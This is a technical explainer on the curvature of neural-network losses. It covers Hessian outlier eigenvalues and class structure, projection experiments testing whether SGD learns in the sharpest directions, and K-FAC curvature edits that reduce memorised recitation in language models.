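The matrix S has pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere. For three equally likely classes, its rows are (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), (−1/9, 2/9, −1/9) and (−1/9, −1/9, 2/9). Multiplying S by (1, 1, 1) gives zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying S by any vector whose entries sum to zero gives a third of that vector, so the eigenvalues are 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

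With C classes, each example contributes at most C − 1 directions to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. A thousand examples with ten classes contribute at most 9,000 directions, so in a network with a million parameters, this part has at least 991,000 zero eigenvalues.

There is also a simple formula for the Gauss-Newton curvature along a unit vector v. Let aₖ be the rate at which class k's score changes as the parameters move along v. One example's contribution is then

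Σpₖaₖ² − (Σpₖaₖ)²,

which is the variance of the score changes when each class is weighted by its probability. A direction is therefore sharp if it changes the relative scores of classes that the network considers plausible. Confident examples count for less. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the eigenvalues of S fall to 0.029, 0.010 and 0.

As the network fits the data, pₖ − yₖ approaches zero and the residual part shrinks. But with cross-entropy loss, S shrinks at a similar rate, so a good fit alone does not make the residual part negligible. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) also assume that the errors are uncorrelated with the curvature of the scores, which would make their products largely cancel in the average.

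Measurements support this assumption for the outliers. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2018) describes earlier findings that the outliers came from the Gauss-Newton part and most of the bulk from the residual part. Only the residual part can produce negative eigenvalues, and Sagun and colleagues found that, after training, these were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. This is another reason to be cautious about the very large negative values in the 120-billion-parameter model.

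### What the outliers are in classifiers

Papyan explains the number of outliers by sorting the score gradients into groups. For each example and each class k, define the vector

δ = √pₖ(∇zₖ − Σⱼpⱼ∇zⱼ),

which compares the gradient of one score with the probability-weighted average of all of them. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the average over examples of the sum of δδᵀ over all k. It is a second-moment matrix, since nobody has subtracted the mean of the δ vectors, and those means produce the outliers.

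Papyan first averages the vectors that share both a correct class c and a score class k. Ten classes give 100 such cross-class means. He then averages the nine with k ≠ c for each correct class, which leaves ten class means. The second-moment matrix of these ten vectors, multiplied by nine, has eigenvalues close to the ten largest of the full Gauss-Newton matrix. One can compute these approximate eigenvalues from the 10 × 10 table of inner products between the class means, without the Lanczos algorithm.

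When the network is confident and correct, the weighted average is almost ∇z_c, so each δ with k ≠ c is close to √pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇z_c). The cross-class means of one correct class form a cluster because they all contain −∇z_c, the direction that lowers the score of the correct class. If the gradients of different scores have equal lengths and are at right angles, this shared term gives any two of these vectors a cosine of ½. The leading eigenvectors therefore combine changes that weaken or strengthen the correct class on its own examples.

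This explanation does not hold early in training, when all the probabilities are nearly equal and δ depends mainly on the score class k and hardly on the correct class. Papyan found that in two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the cross-class means first clustered by score class. They switched to clustering by correct class at around the 18th pass through the data in ResNet-50 and the 10th in VGG16.

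The evidence covers three architectures on three smaller datasets and the two ImageNet models, with many training set sizes. The approximation always gives slightly smaller eigenvalues than the real ones because it omits terms that can only add curvature. It also does not specify how the class means combine into individual eigenvectors.

### Counting the outliers

An analyst can easily find the expected number of outliers by chance, because the count depends on where they set the cutoff. Sagun and colleagues trained networks with about 4,000 to 5,500 parameters on artificial data with a known number of clusters, one per class, and computed the full Hessian. They separated the outliers from the bulk in three ways: at the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, at the largest ratio between them, and at a threshold chosen from the bend in the plot. The table shows some of the results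 for gradient descent (GD) and SGD.

| Training | Nonlinear function | Clusters | Largest difference | Largest ratio | Bend in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | tanh | 5 | 2 | 17 | – |
| GD | ReLU | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| GD | ReLU | 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| GD | ReLU | 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |
| SGD | ReLU | 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| SGD | ReLU | 20 | 2 | 3 | 21 |

The bend usually gave a count close to the number of clusters, but finding it requires the most judgement, and the analysts knew what count to expect. An analyst who had decided in advance to use the largest ratio would have counted 17 outliers for five clusters.

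Modern classifiers have the same problem. Vigna and Bontemps trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, and obtained these values from one Lanczos run with 128 images:

829, 578, 311, 244, 153, 113, 59, 20.5, about 0, and −1.1.

They describe the first eight eigenvalues as clear outliers because the median eigenvalue of the bulk was 0.013. The largest ratio between consecutive eigenvalues also gives eight outliers, but the largest difference gives two. In another run with 128 images, the ninth eigenvalue was 55.8. The count of eight may therefore be the result of too short a run, since ten steps can return at most ten values and some of those may describe the bulk.

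Vigna and Bontemps interpret the ninth value, near zero, as the direction of the global mean, which they expect to be weak. By contrast, Papyan later attributes the largest outlier to the global mean and the next nine to differences between classes. A longer run would help settle the count, and projecting the global mean onto the eigenvectors would show which contains it.

### Changing the weights along the outliers

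If the outliers encode differences between classes, then moving the weights along them should change the accuracy of particular classes. Vigna and Bontemps tested this directly. For each eigenvector qᵢ and each class, they measured

(accuracy at θ + εqᵢ − accuracy at θ − εqᵢ) / 2ε.

Moving one way along the leading eigenvector improved accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs but reduced it on planes and horses. Other eigenvectors affected cats and dogs in opposite ways, and none of the eigenvectors corresponded to a single class.

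They then used these measurements to even out the classifier's performance, a procedure they call Hessian Surgery. At each step, a solver chose a combination of the top nine eigenvectors, with a total length of at most 0.02, that should help weak classes without harming strong ones much. They recomputed the eigenvectors after each step because the curvature changes as the weights move. After eight successful steps, accuracy on 5,000 held-out images had changed as follows:

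| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Dogs | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| Horses | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| All classes | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Standard deviation between classes | 8.57 points | 5.52 points |

This is good evidence that the sharp directions affect the balance between classes, but weaker evidence about what they represent. A network can classify more cats correctly by predicting "cat" more often, and adjusting the ten output biases could have a similar effect. Vigna and Bontemps compared their method with several others, but not with tuning the biases on the same images, which would have been a useful control.

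The effect was also much smaller with more classes. On CIFAR-100, using 45 of the expected 99 directions reduced the standard deviation on held-out images only from 16.28 to 16.02 points.

Vigna and Bontemps make the stronger claim that information about the classes is concentrated in nine of 23.6 million directions. To support it, they moved the weights a total distance of 2 at right angles to those nine directions. The loss changed from 0.5295 to 0.5293, and no class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

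However, a random direction would have looked equally flat even if the outliers had not been removed from it. The eight large eigenvalues add up to about 2,306, so they contribute an average curvature of 2,306/23,555,082, or about 0.0001, along a random unit vector. Moving a distance of 2 along that vector would raise the loss by ½ × 2² × 0.0001, or 0.0002, whereas moving only 0.02 along the leading eigenvector would raise it by about 0.17. The experiment shows that most directions are flat, but directions with a small component along every outlier are flat too.

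Another of their experiments is evidence against the claim. They continued training the adjusted network but removed the part of each gradient in the top nine directions, which they recomputed once per pass through the data. Accuracy on cats still fell from 76.1% to 71.0%. The standard deviation between classes rose from 5.52 to 7.53 points, compared with 8.64 under ordinary training. Vigna and Bontemps suggest that the sharp directions rotated during each pass, so training was no longer confined to the bulk. Recomputing the directions more often would test this. If class accuracies still changed, that would mean the bulk also affects them.

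### Outliers in language models

Much less is known about what the sharp directions mean in language models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports isolated outlier eigenvalues in Pythia-160M but does not examine their eigenvectors. Meterez and colleagues found a group of large eigenvalues whose number depended on vocabulary size. One would expect this if tokens act as classes, but the number of eigenvalues is weak evidence of what the directions mean.

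The Gauss-Newton formula applies unchanged because a language model also ends in a softmax. A direction is sharp if, in many contexts, it changes the relative scores of plausible tokens. Suppose a direction raises the score of "the" by 1 and lowers that of "a" by 1. Its contribution to the curvature is 1 in a context where each token has probability 0.5, but only 0.04 where "the" has probability 0.99 and "a" has 0.01.

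Frequent tokens probably have the most influence on the leading outliers. In Papyan's analysis, when classes differ in size, each class mean has a weight proportional to the number of examples in its class. A token that makes up 5% of a text therefore has 5,000 times the weight of one that makes up 0.001%, if their class means are equally long. The leading outliers may reflect common words and punctuation more than subject matter or reasoning, but this prediction needs testing.

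One could test it as follows:

1. Compute the leading eigenvectors on two separate samples of text and keep the subspace on which they agree.
2. Move the weights slightly in both directions along a vector v from that subspace, and record how much each token's score changes on new text.
3. Calculate the probability-weighted variance of these changes at every position, and read the positions where it is largest.
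4. Check which tokens gain and which lose there, and see whether the same contrast appears throughout the text.
5. Average the δ vectors by correct next token, and measure how much of v lies in the span of these averages.

The last step checks whether most of v lies in the span of a few common tokens' averages. If it does, the direction resembles the class outliers in image classifiers. If not, it may depend on a property of the context that many different tokens share. Both this check and the contrasts in step 4 need a comparison with random directions.

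### Dependence on parametrisation

Even an accurate and well-labelled eigenvector may describe how someone wrote down the network more than the function it computes. Sagun and colleagues cite work by Dinh and colleagues from 2017 showing that a sharp minimum can still generalise well, and note that all such measures of sharpness are relative. A network with only two weights shows the problem. Let it multiply its input by a and then by b, and let the target be the input itself, so that the loss is

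L = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss is zero whenever ab = 1, and the Hessian there has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0, and the leading eigenvector is proportional to (b, a).

| Weights (a, b) | Function | Largest eigenvalue | Leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | output = input | 2 | (0.707, 0.707) |
| (10, 0.1) | output = input | 100.01 | (0.010, 0.99995) |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but the second looks 50 times as sharp. Its leading eigenvector lies almost wholly along b, but only because b is small and its input is large. Adding 0.1 to b doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to a raises it by 1%. The eigenvector's direction is therefore not evidence that the second layer matters more.

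The same rescaling is possible in larger networks with ReLU, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes the Hessian but not the function. Claims that one layer is sharper than another, or one network flatter than another, need to be checked against such rescaling.

One option is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight, which replaces Hᵢⱼ with |θᵢ|Hᵢⱼ|θⱼ|. In the example, both networks then have the same matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1)/√2. But a weight of zero disappears from the analysis, even if changing it would affect the loss.

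The right scale depends on the question. To study the stability of training with an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, Kalra and colleagues use P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where P contains Adam's scaling factors. To find out how a direction affects the network's outputs, one can move the weights along it until the outputs change by a fixed amount, then compare which outputs changed. In the two-weight example, this comparison gives the same result for both networks.

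## Testing whether the sharpest directions carry the learning

Networks can learn without moving along the sharpest directions, where the loss reacts most strongly, even though the gradient lies mostly along them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that, after a short period of training, the gradient lay almost entirely in the span of the top few Hessian eigenvectors. This seemed to suggest that training happens mainly in that span. Later experiments reproduced the finding but showed that networks stop improving when their weights can move only within the span, and keep improving when researchers remove it from every update.

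### The original observation

For a classifier with k classes, the dominant subspace is the span of the top k Hessian eigenvectors, since the number of outliers roughly matches the number of classes. The bulk subspace is everything at right angles to it. If g is the gradient over the whole training set and g_dom its projection onto the dominant subspace, Gur-Ari and colleagues measured

f = |g_dom|² / |g|².

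They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In the first network, a random direction would have an f of about 0.0001, because the dominant subspace has 10 of about 90,000 dimensions. The measured f started small and soon rose close to 1. After about 100 steps, the dominant subspace changed little, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it.

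They tested more cases with the cosine between g and Hg, which takes less compute because it needs only one Hessian-vector product. It averaged 0.86 to 0.99, even for networks trained on random labels. The cosine is less specific than f because it equals 1 for a gradient along any eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, however small.

A short calculation connects alignment to learning. A small gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η|g|². The same step confined to the dominant subspace lowers it by about η|g_dom|², which is nearly as much if f is close to 1. Gur-Ari and colleagues noted that this assumes the loss is nearly linear over the step. They also warned that repeatedly updating with the projected gradient might change the course of training, and left testing this to later work.

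They illustrated the effect with a solvable model, a classifier without hidden layers that separates two very tight clusters. The loss in this model is exactly flat along the bulk directions, so the gradient lies in the dominant subspace. The model reproduces the alignment, but we can't use it to tell whether the bulk directions matter in networks where the loss is only nearly flat along them.

### Training in one subspace at a time

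Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the missing experiment on three small networks: a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a two-class sentiment dataset. They measured alignment as |g_dom|/|g|, which is the square root of f, so an alignment of 0.95 corresponds to an f of 0.90.

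They trained each network with ordinary SGD until a moving average of the alignment passed 0.95. They then compared three ways of continuing: ordinary SGD, SGD with each update projected onto the dominant subspace, and SGD with each update projected onto the bulk. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

When the updates used only the dominant part of the gradient, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. With only the bulk part, the loss fell about as fast as in the unmodified run, even though at an alignment of 0.95 this part has only √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of the gradient's full length.

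Training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty to learn when dominant-only training stalled. It also stalled with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, and in two standard image architectures, VGG11 and ResNet8.

Vigna and Bontemps suspected that their network kept changing without its sharpest directions because those directions rotated between updates of the projection. Song and colleagues' result suggests that a network can keep learning in the bulk even without that rotation.

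### How noise produces the alignment

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has only two parameters,

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

The loss 500x² + 0.5y² has a Hessian with eigenvalue 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so its surface is a valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently towards y = 0. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), and its x component is 99.9% as long as the whole gradient. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss while y contributes 0.125, so 71% of the remaining loss lies along y. The direction in which the loss is steepest can therefore be a poor guide to where most of the remaining improvement lies.

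Gur-Ari and colleagues' calculation is correct for a single step without noise. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a step along x alone lowers the loss by 0.0095, which is 99.7% of the full step's reduction. But each such step shrinks x by 10%, so the reductions soon become negligible and the loss settles at 0.125.

Without minibatch noise, x would shrink almost to zero early in training, and the gradient would then point along y. In the example, the loss is the average of two training examples with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and SGD picks one at random for each step. At y = 0.5, this choice adds or subtracts 50 from the gradient along x, which moves x by 0.005. This noise balances the gradient's pull towards x = 0 when x is typically about 0.011 away from it, so (0.01, 0.5) is a typical point for SGD. From there, a stochastic step along x raises the loss by 0.003 on average, because the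 noise adds more to the loss than the pull removes.

The same rules give the average loss after 10,000 steps from that point:

| Updates | Loss along x (sharp) | Loss along y (flat) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Unmodified SGD | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Sharp axis only | 0.066 | 0.125 | 0.191 |
| Flat axis only | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.067 |

Sharp-only training makes no progress, as in the real networks. Flat-only training makes most of the progress but ends with a higher loss than unmodified SGD, because x keeps the value it had at the switch. In the real networks, bulk-only training kept up with SGD, so the sharp directions probably accounted for a smaller share of the remaining loss than in this example.

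If noise causes the alignment, removing the noise should remove it. Song and colleagues tested this by switching the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. The alignment immediately dropped almost to zero, while the loss and the top eigenvalues continued smoothly. Switching from full-batch descent to SGD brought it back just as quickly. From the same starting weights, the two methods also followed nearly the same path, although their gradients were almost perpendicular. Smaller batches gave stronger alignment with similar loss curves.

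Gur-Ari and colleagues had considered the argument that gradient descent first removes the gradient's components along the sharp directions, leaving the gradient in the bulk. They rejected it, partly because they treated the bulk as exactly flat. But in the full-batch runs at small learning rates, the gradient moved into the bulk.

Minibatch noise is also strongest in the sharp directions. In *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) compared the Hessian with the second-moment matrix of the gradients of individual examples. In their ten-class problems, the top ten-dimensional subspaces of the two matrices overlapped almost completely throughout training. But the gradient can align with the sharp directions even when the noise isn't concentrated there. When Song and colleagues added noise of equal size in every direction to full-batch descent, alignment still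 increased with the amount of noise. Curvature alone can produce this effect, because equal displacements produce much larger gradients along sharp directions than along flat ones.

### Large learning rates

At large learning rates, the gradient aligns with the dominant subspace even without minibatch noise. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. At a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. At 21, it lands 10% further away, so the oscillation grows.

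Sharpness, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers around it. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability in 2021. Song and colleagues attribute the gradient's alignment with the sharpest directions in this regime to self-stabilisation, which Damian and colleagues described in 2023. The weights oscillate along the top eigenvector without diverging, while the loss falls through movement at right angles to it. The gradient is large along the top eigenvector, but successive steps in that direction mostly cancel out.

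In the MNIST network with a learning rate of 0.1, alignment jumped close to 1 as the sharpness reached 20. Dominant-only training again failed to lower the loss, and bulk-only training again worked about as well as the unmodified method. With minibatches and a large learning rate, minibatch noise and oscillation both contribute to the alignment. One can distinguish them by briefly continuing training with full batches at the same learning rate. If the alignment disappears, it came from minibatch noise, but if it remains while the sharpness is near 2/η, it comes from oscillation.

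Momentum also separates oscillation from progress, because it sums successive gradients, giving older ones less weight, so that steady components accumulate and alternating ones cancel. Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate for each subspace, which is how far an update moves against the gradient in that subspace, relative to the gradient's length. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps for the transformer, with a nominal learning rate of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

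| Optimiser | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

With the momentum setting used here, a constant gradient would have an effective rate of 0.1. The rate in the bulk was close to this, but momentum did not raise the rate in the dominant subspace. Optimisers that trained faster had a higher effective rate in the bulk. Updates from Adam and from SGD with momentum were less aligned with the dominant subspace than those of plain SGD, but the loss still stopped falling when they were projected onto that subspace.

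### Changing the size of each part

The optimisers differ in many ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that the bulk rate sets the speed. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on a transformer with 2 million parameters. After confirming that dominant-only training stalls, they multiplied the dominant and bulk parts of each SGD update by separate factors from 0.1 to 3. Changing the dominant factor hardly affected training speed, but larger values made the loss spike more often. Tripling the bulk part sped up training considerably, but tripling both parts made training diverge.

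They then used this to speed up training. In two image classifiers, halving the dominant part and quadrupling the bulk part reached the same accuracy in 50 passes through the data as the baseline did in 200. Zhou and colleagues also report roughly halving the training time of language models with 72 and 134 million parameters. For the language models, they estimated the dominant directions separately for each block of parameters, using PCA on recent updates, so this result supports the practical method more than a claim about the exact Hessian eigenvectors.

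PCA on the updates and PCA on the weights can rank directions in opposite orders. Over the 10,000 steps of unmodified SGD in the two-parameter example, the updates vary more than 40 times as much along the sharp axis as along the flat one, but the positions spread about 12 times as much along the flat axis. The first component of the updates therefore shows the oscillation, while the first component of the positions shows the progress. Song and colleagues use this distinction to explain why Tao Li and colleagues could train a ResNet8 in only 15 dimensions in 2023. Those dimensions came from PCA on the path of the weights, so they were not the dominant subspace.

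Distributed training gives the same result. In Local SGD, several workers start from the same weights, take a few steps on different minibatches and then average their weights. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained an MNIST network with four workers and five local steps. Training stalled when they kept only the dominant part of each averaged update, but closely tracked the normal run when they kept only the bulk part.

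They also found that the differences between workers reveal much of the dominant subspace without any Hessian calculation. For an eigenvector with curvature λ and noise variance σ², their approximation makes the variance of these differences proportional to

σ²[1 + (1 − ηλ)² + (1 − ηλ)⁴ + …],

with one term per local step. When ηλ is below 1, curvature shrinks the bracket. With five steps, it is about 5 for a flat direction and 1.33 for one with ηλ = 0.5. Workers therefore disagree more along the sharp direction only if the noise variance there is at least 3.75 times as large. Dimlioglu and colleagues cite evidence that noise grows with curvature, but the estimate could miss a sharp direction with little noise.

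### Leaving out the dominant subspace from the start

Song and colleagues removed the dominant subspace only after a period of normal training. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, also removed it from the first step onward. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 5,000 images. Each range covers runs that used different numbers of examples to estimate the Hessian.

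| Network | Learning rate | Ordinary SGD | Without the top ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 39.7% | 38.6–39.0% |
| Fully connected | 0.05 | 39.7% | 29.0–38.4% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 40.8% | 29.7–40.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 42.0% | 42.3–42.4% |
| Convolutional | 0.01 | 54.8% | 53.5–53.9% |

Bulk-only training worked from scratch at small learning rates but was unreliable at larger ones, where the loss sometimes diverged. At a learning rate of 0.1, removing 20 directions reduced the fully connected network's accuracy to between 19.9% and 32.5%.

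The sharpness explains much of this. In ordinary training it rose and then levelled off, but in bulk-only training it kept rising, and so did the eigenvalues outside the removed subspace. This is probably because the oscillations that normally hold sharpness near its limit require movement along the sharpest directions, which bulk-only training removes. Once an eigenvalue outside the removed subspace also exceeds 2/η, the remaining updates become unstable. Moving along the dominant subspace thus helps keep training stable, even though it does little to lower the loss.

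The dominant directions also matter more at the start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to dominant-only updates at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and bulk-only training was slower in this phase. This early behavior is easier to reconcile with Ben Arous and colleagues' proofs, in which SGD learns simple clusters by moving the weights into the top Hessian eigenvectors. Updates along the leading directions can reduce the loss while a network learns the most obvious differences between classes, and then stop doing so soon afterwards.

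Most of these results concern training loss. When Zakarin and Singh varied the sizes of the dominant and bulk parts of the step, larger bulk parts gave lower training loss, but test accuracy was best when the dominant part had relatively more weight. The dominant subspace may therefore affect which solution the network reaches and how well that solution generalises.

It is also unclear how many eigenvectors, k, to include in the dominant subspace of a language model. The projection experiments used classifiers with a few classes, and the number of classes suggests a natural value for k. Zhou and colleagues say that a few tens of eigenvectors are enough for a large language model. Meterez and colleagues found a much larger group, whose size depends on the vocabulary. Results for one cut-off may not hold for the other.

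### Another meaning of "bulk"

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) appears to find the opposite. It reports that training confined to the "bulk" fails, while training outside it works about as well as normal. But its bulk comes from a different matrix, the training Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. The singular values of this matrix show whether training enlarges or shrinks a small change to the initial weights. For a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, about 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1, and the bulk is the span of the matching singular vectors.

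The definitions of the bulk differ if we add a third parameter, z, that has no effect on the loss to the two-parameter example. After 10,000 steps of full-batch descent, a small change to the starting value of x has vanished, a change to y has shrunk to 37% of its original size, and a change to z remains at full size. The training Jacobian therefore has singular values of about 0, 0.37 and 1, and its bulk contains only z. The Hessian's bulk also contains y, so training confined to it can lower the loss substantially, whereas training confined to z cannot lower it at all.

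The dimensions of the digit classifier fit this explanation. With ten classes, its dominant subspace would have ten dimensions and its Hessian bulk 4,800. About 1,800 of these 4,800 must lie outside the training Jacobian's bulk, which leaves many directions available for learning. Belrose and Scherlis also found that moving the trained weights along the Jacobian's bulk directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images, as expected of directions like z.

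### Running the test

The same procedure can test any claim that learning happens along particular directions, whether they come from the Hessian, from PCA on the weights or from another matrix. It resembles the ablation of activation components, but it changes the updates during training instead of the activations of a finished network:

1. Train normally until the spectral pattern appears, then save the weights and the state of the optimiser.
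2. Continue from there with unmodified updates.
3. Repeat with the chosen directions projected out of every update, and again with only those directions kept. Use the same minibatches in all three runs.
4. Recompute the directions often enough that doing so more often makes no difference. Zakarin and Singh found that intervals of up to 100 steps had a negligible effect.
5. Compare training loss, test accuracy and sharpness, and repeat with other batch sizes and learning rates.

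| Only these directions | Without these directions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | Stalls | The directions carry the learning |
| Stalls | Learns | Other directions carry the learning |
| Learns | Learns | Either set is enough |
| Stalls | Stalls | The network needs both |

As with ablation, both projected runs need a comparison with random directions. A network restricted to ten random directions would probably also stall, and removing ten random directions from thousands would change almost nothing. Projection also shortens the updates, so a run that learns slowly needs a comparison with unprojected updates scaled down to the same length.

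## Using curvature to separate memorised from shared computation

Much of the learning can happen in flat directions, and some of them may store what a network has memorised. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a language model's weights with low average curvature. The model then stopped reciting most of the training text it had memorised, but it also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. This kind of edit requires both the flat and the sharp directions, but a Lanczos run finds only a few extreme eigenvectors, so Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015.

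### K-FAC for one weight matrix

Let W be a weight matrix, a the activation vector going into it and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient with respect to W on one example is then gaᵀ. If W moves along uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors, the loss changes at the rate (uᵀg)(vᵀa). The curvature along uvᵀ is the average of

(uᵀg)²(vᵀa)².

This is the curvature given by the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy loss. The formula requires computing g with labels sampled from the model's predictions, so the method needs no labelled data.

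K-FAC assumes that activations and gradients are independent, which turns the average of the product into a product of averages. Let A be the average of aaᵀ and G the average of ggᵀ. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the curvature along uvᵀ is λμ. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and G together have two million.

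The edit then works as follows:

1. Run text through the model and collect A and G. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, in sequences of 512.
2. Compute the eigenvectors uᵢ of G and vⱼ of A.
3. Rank every pair by its product λᵢμⱼ.
4. Rewrite W as the sum of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Keep the highest-ranked pairs until their products reach a chosen share of the total, and set the other Cᵢⱼ to zero.

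Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The largest pair accounts for 72% of the total, so an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature removes the other three pairs.

The ranking leaves out the size of each Cᵢⱼ, so a pair with low curvature isn't always safe to remove. Near a minimum, removing a pair with curvature λμ raises the loss by about ½λμC². Removing a pair with a curvature of 0.01 and C = 20 raises the loss by about 2, while removing one with a curvature of 1 and C = 1 raises it by about 0.5.

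### Why memorised items look sharp alone and flat together

Removing low-curvature pairs to reduce memorisation seems to contradict many earlier studies, which associated memorisation with high curvature. The findings differ because those studies measured curvature one example at a time, whereas K-FAC averages it over many.

Suppose a network has memorised 100 items, and the loss on each item has a curvature of 100 along that item's own direction and zero along the other items' directions. The loss on every item also has a curvature of 5 along one shared direction. For any single item, the memorised direction is 20 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over the items, each memorised direction has a curvature of 100/100 = 1, while the shared direction still has 5.

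Averaging makes the curvature of each memorised direction small. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling, but strictly they can't, because no example contributes negative curvature to the Fisher matrix. In this example, the memorised directions together still account for 100 of the total curvature of 105. Keeping 60% of the curvature, or 63, would keep the shared direction and 58 of the memorised ones, so the edit would leave more than half of the memorised items intact.

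Repeating an item in the sample also raises the rank of its direction. If one item appears ten times, its direction averages about 9 and ranks above the shared one. This may be why the edited model could still recite the preamble to the US Constitution.

Confidence could also explain the low curvature. An example adds little to the Gauss-Newton matrix if the network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as it often does for text it can recite. Measuring the curvature of single memorised passages would help separate the two explanations, because it should be high if averaging is the cause and low if confidence is. Some of the earlier studies cannot settle this because they measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights.

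Curvature may not identify the items a model repeats most, even when it is reliably linked to memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in image generators, copied training images had higher curvature than others when memorisation began, but curvature could not show how often the model copied a particular image.

### Responses to memorised and ordinary text

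Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised and ordinary text activated different directions. They projected the activations entering OLMo-2 7B's MLPs onto the eigenvectors of A, grouped into bands by curvature. At layer 22, projections onto the half of the eigenvectors with the lowest curvature were 23.1% larger for memorised text, while projections onto the tenth with the highest curvature were 26% larger for ordinary text. The bands in between followed the same trend.

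The difference was larger in a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. In its last layer, the top tenth responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to images with memorised wrong labels. Models trained with more weight decay generally separated the two kinds of image more sharply. Singular vectors of the weights separated the two kinds of text in some layers of the language model, but not in a consistent order, and they showed no such pattern in the vision transformer.

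The result for text may have a simpler explanation. Ordinary text rarely activates the low eigenvectors of A, so any unusual text should activate them more. Many of the memorised passages that Merullo and colleagues print are website boilerplate, code documentation or lists of numbers. A fairer comparison would use boilerplate that the model has not memorised.

### Removing the low-curvature pairs

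Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in each. They tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens from passages in the pretraining data and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. A second test used 512 famous quotations with the last eight tokens missing.

They compared the edit with truncating the weights' singular values and with BalancedSubnet (BSN), a supervised unlearning method. BSN learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on memorised passages and stays low on other text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

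| Method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The K-FAC edit generalised to the quotations much better than BSN, which had trained only on passages from the pretraining data. When it reached a memorised passage, BSN also often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over. The researchers used no memorised text to choose the pairs for the K-FAC edit, but they did use some to choose the layers.

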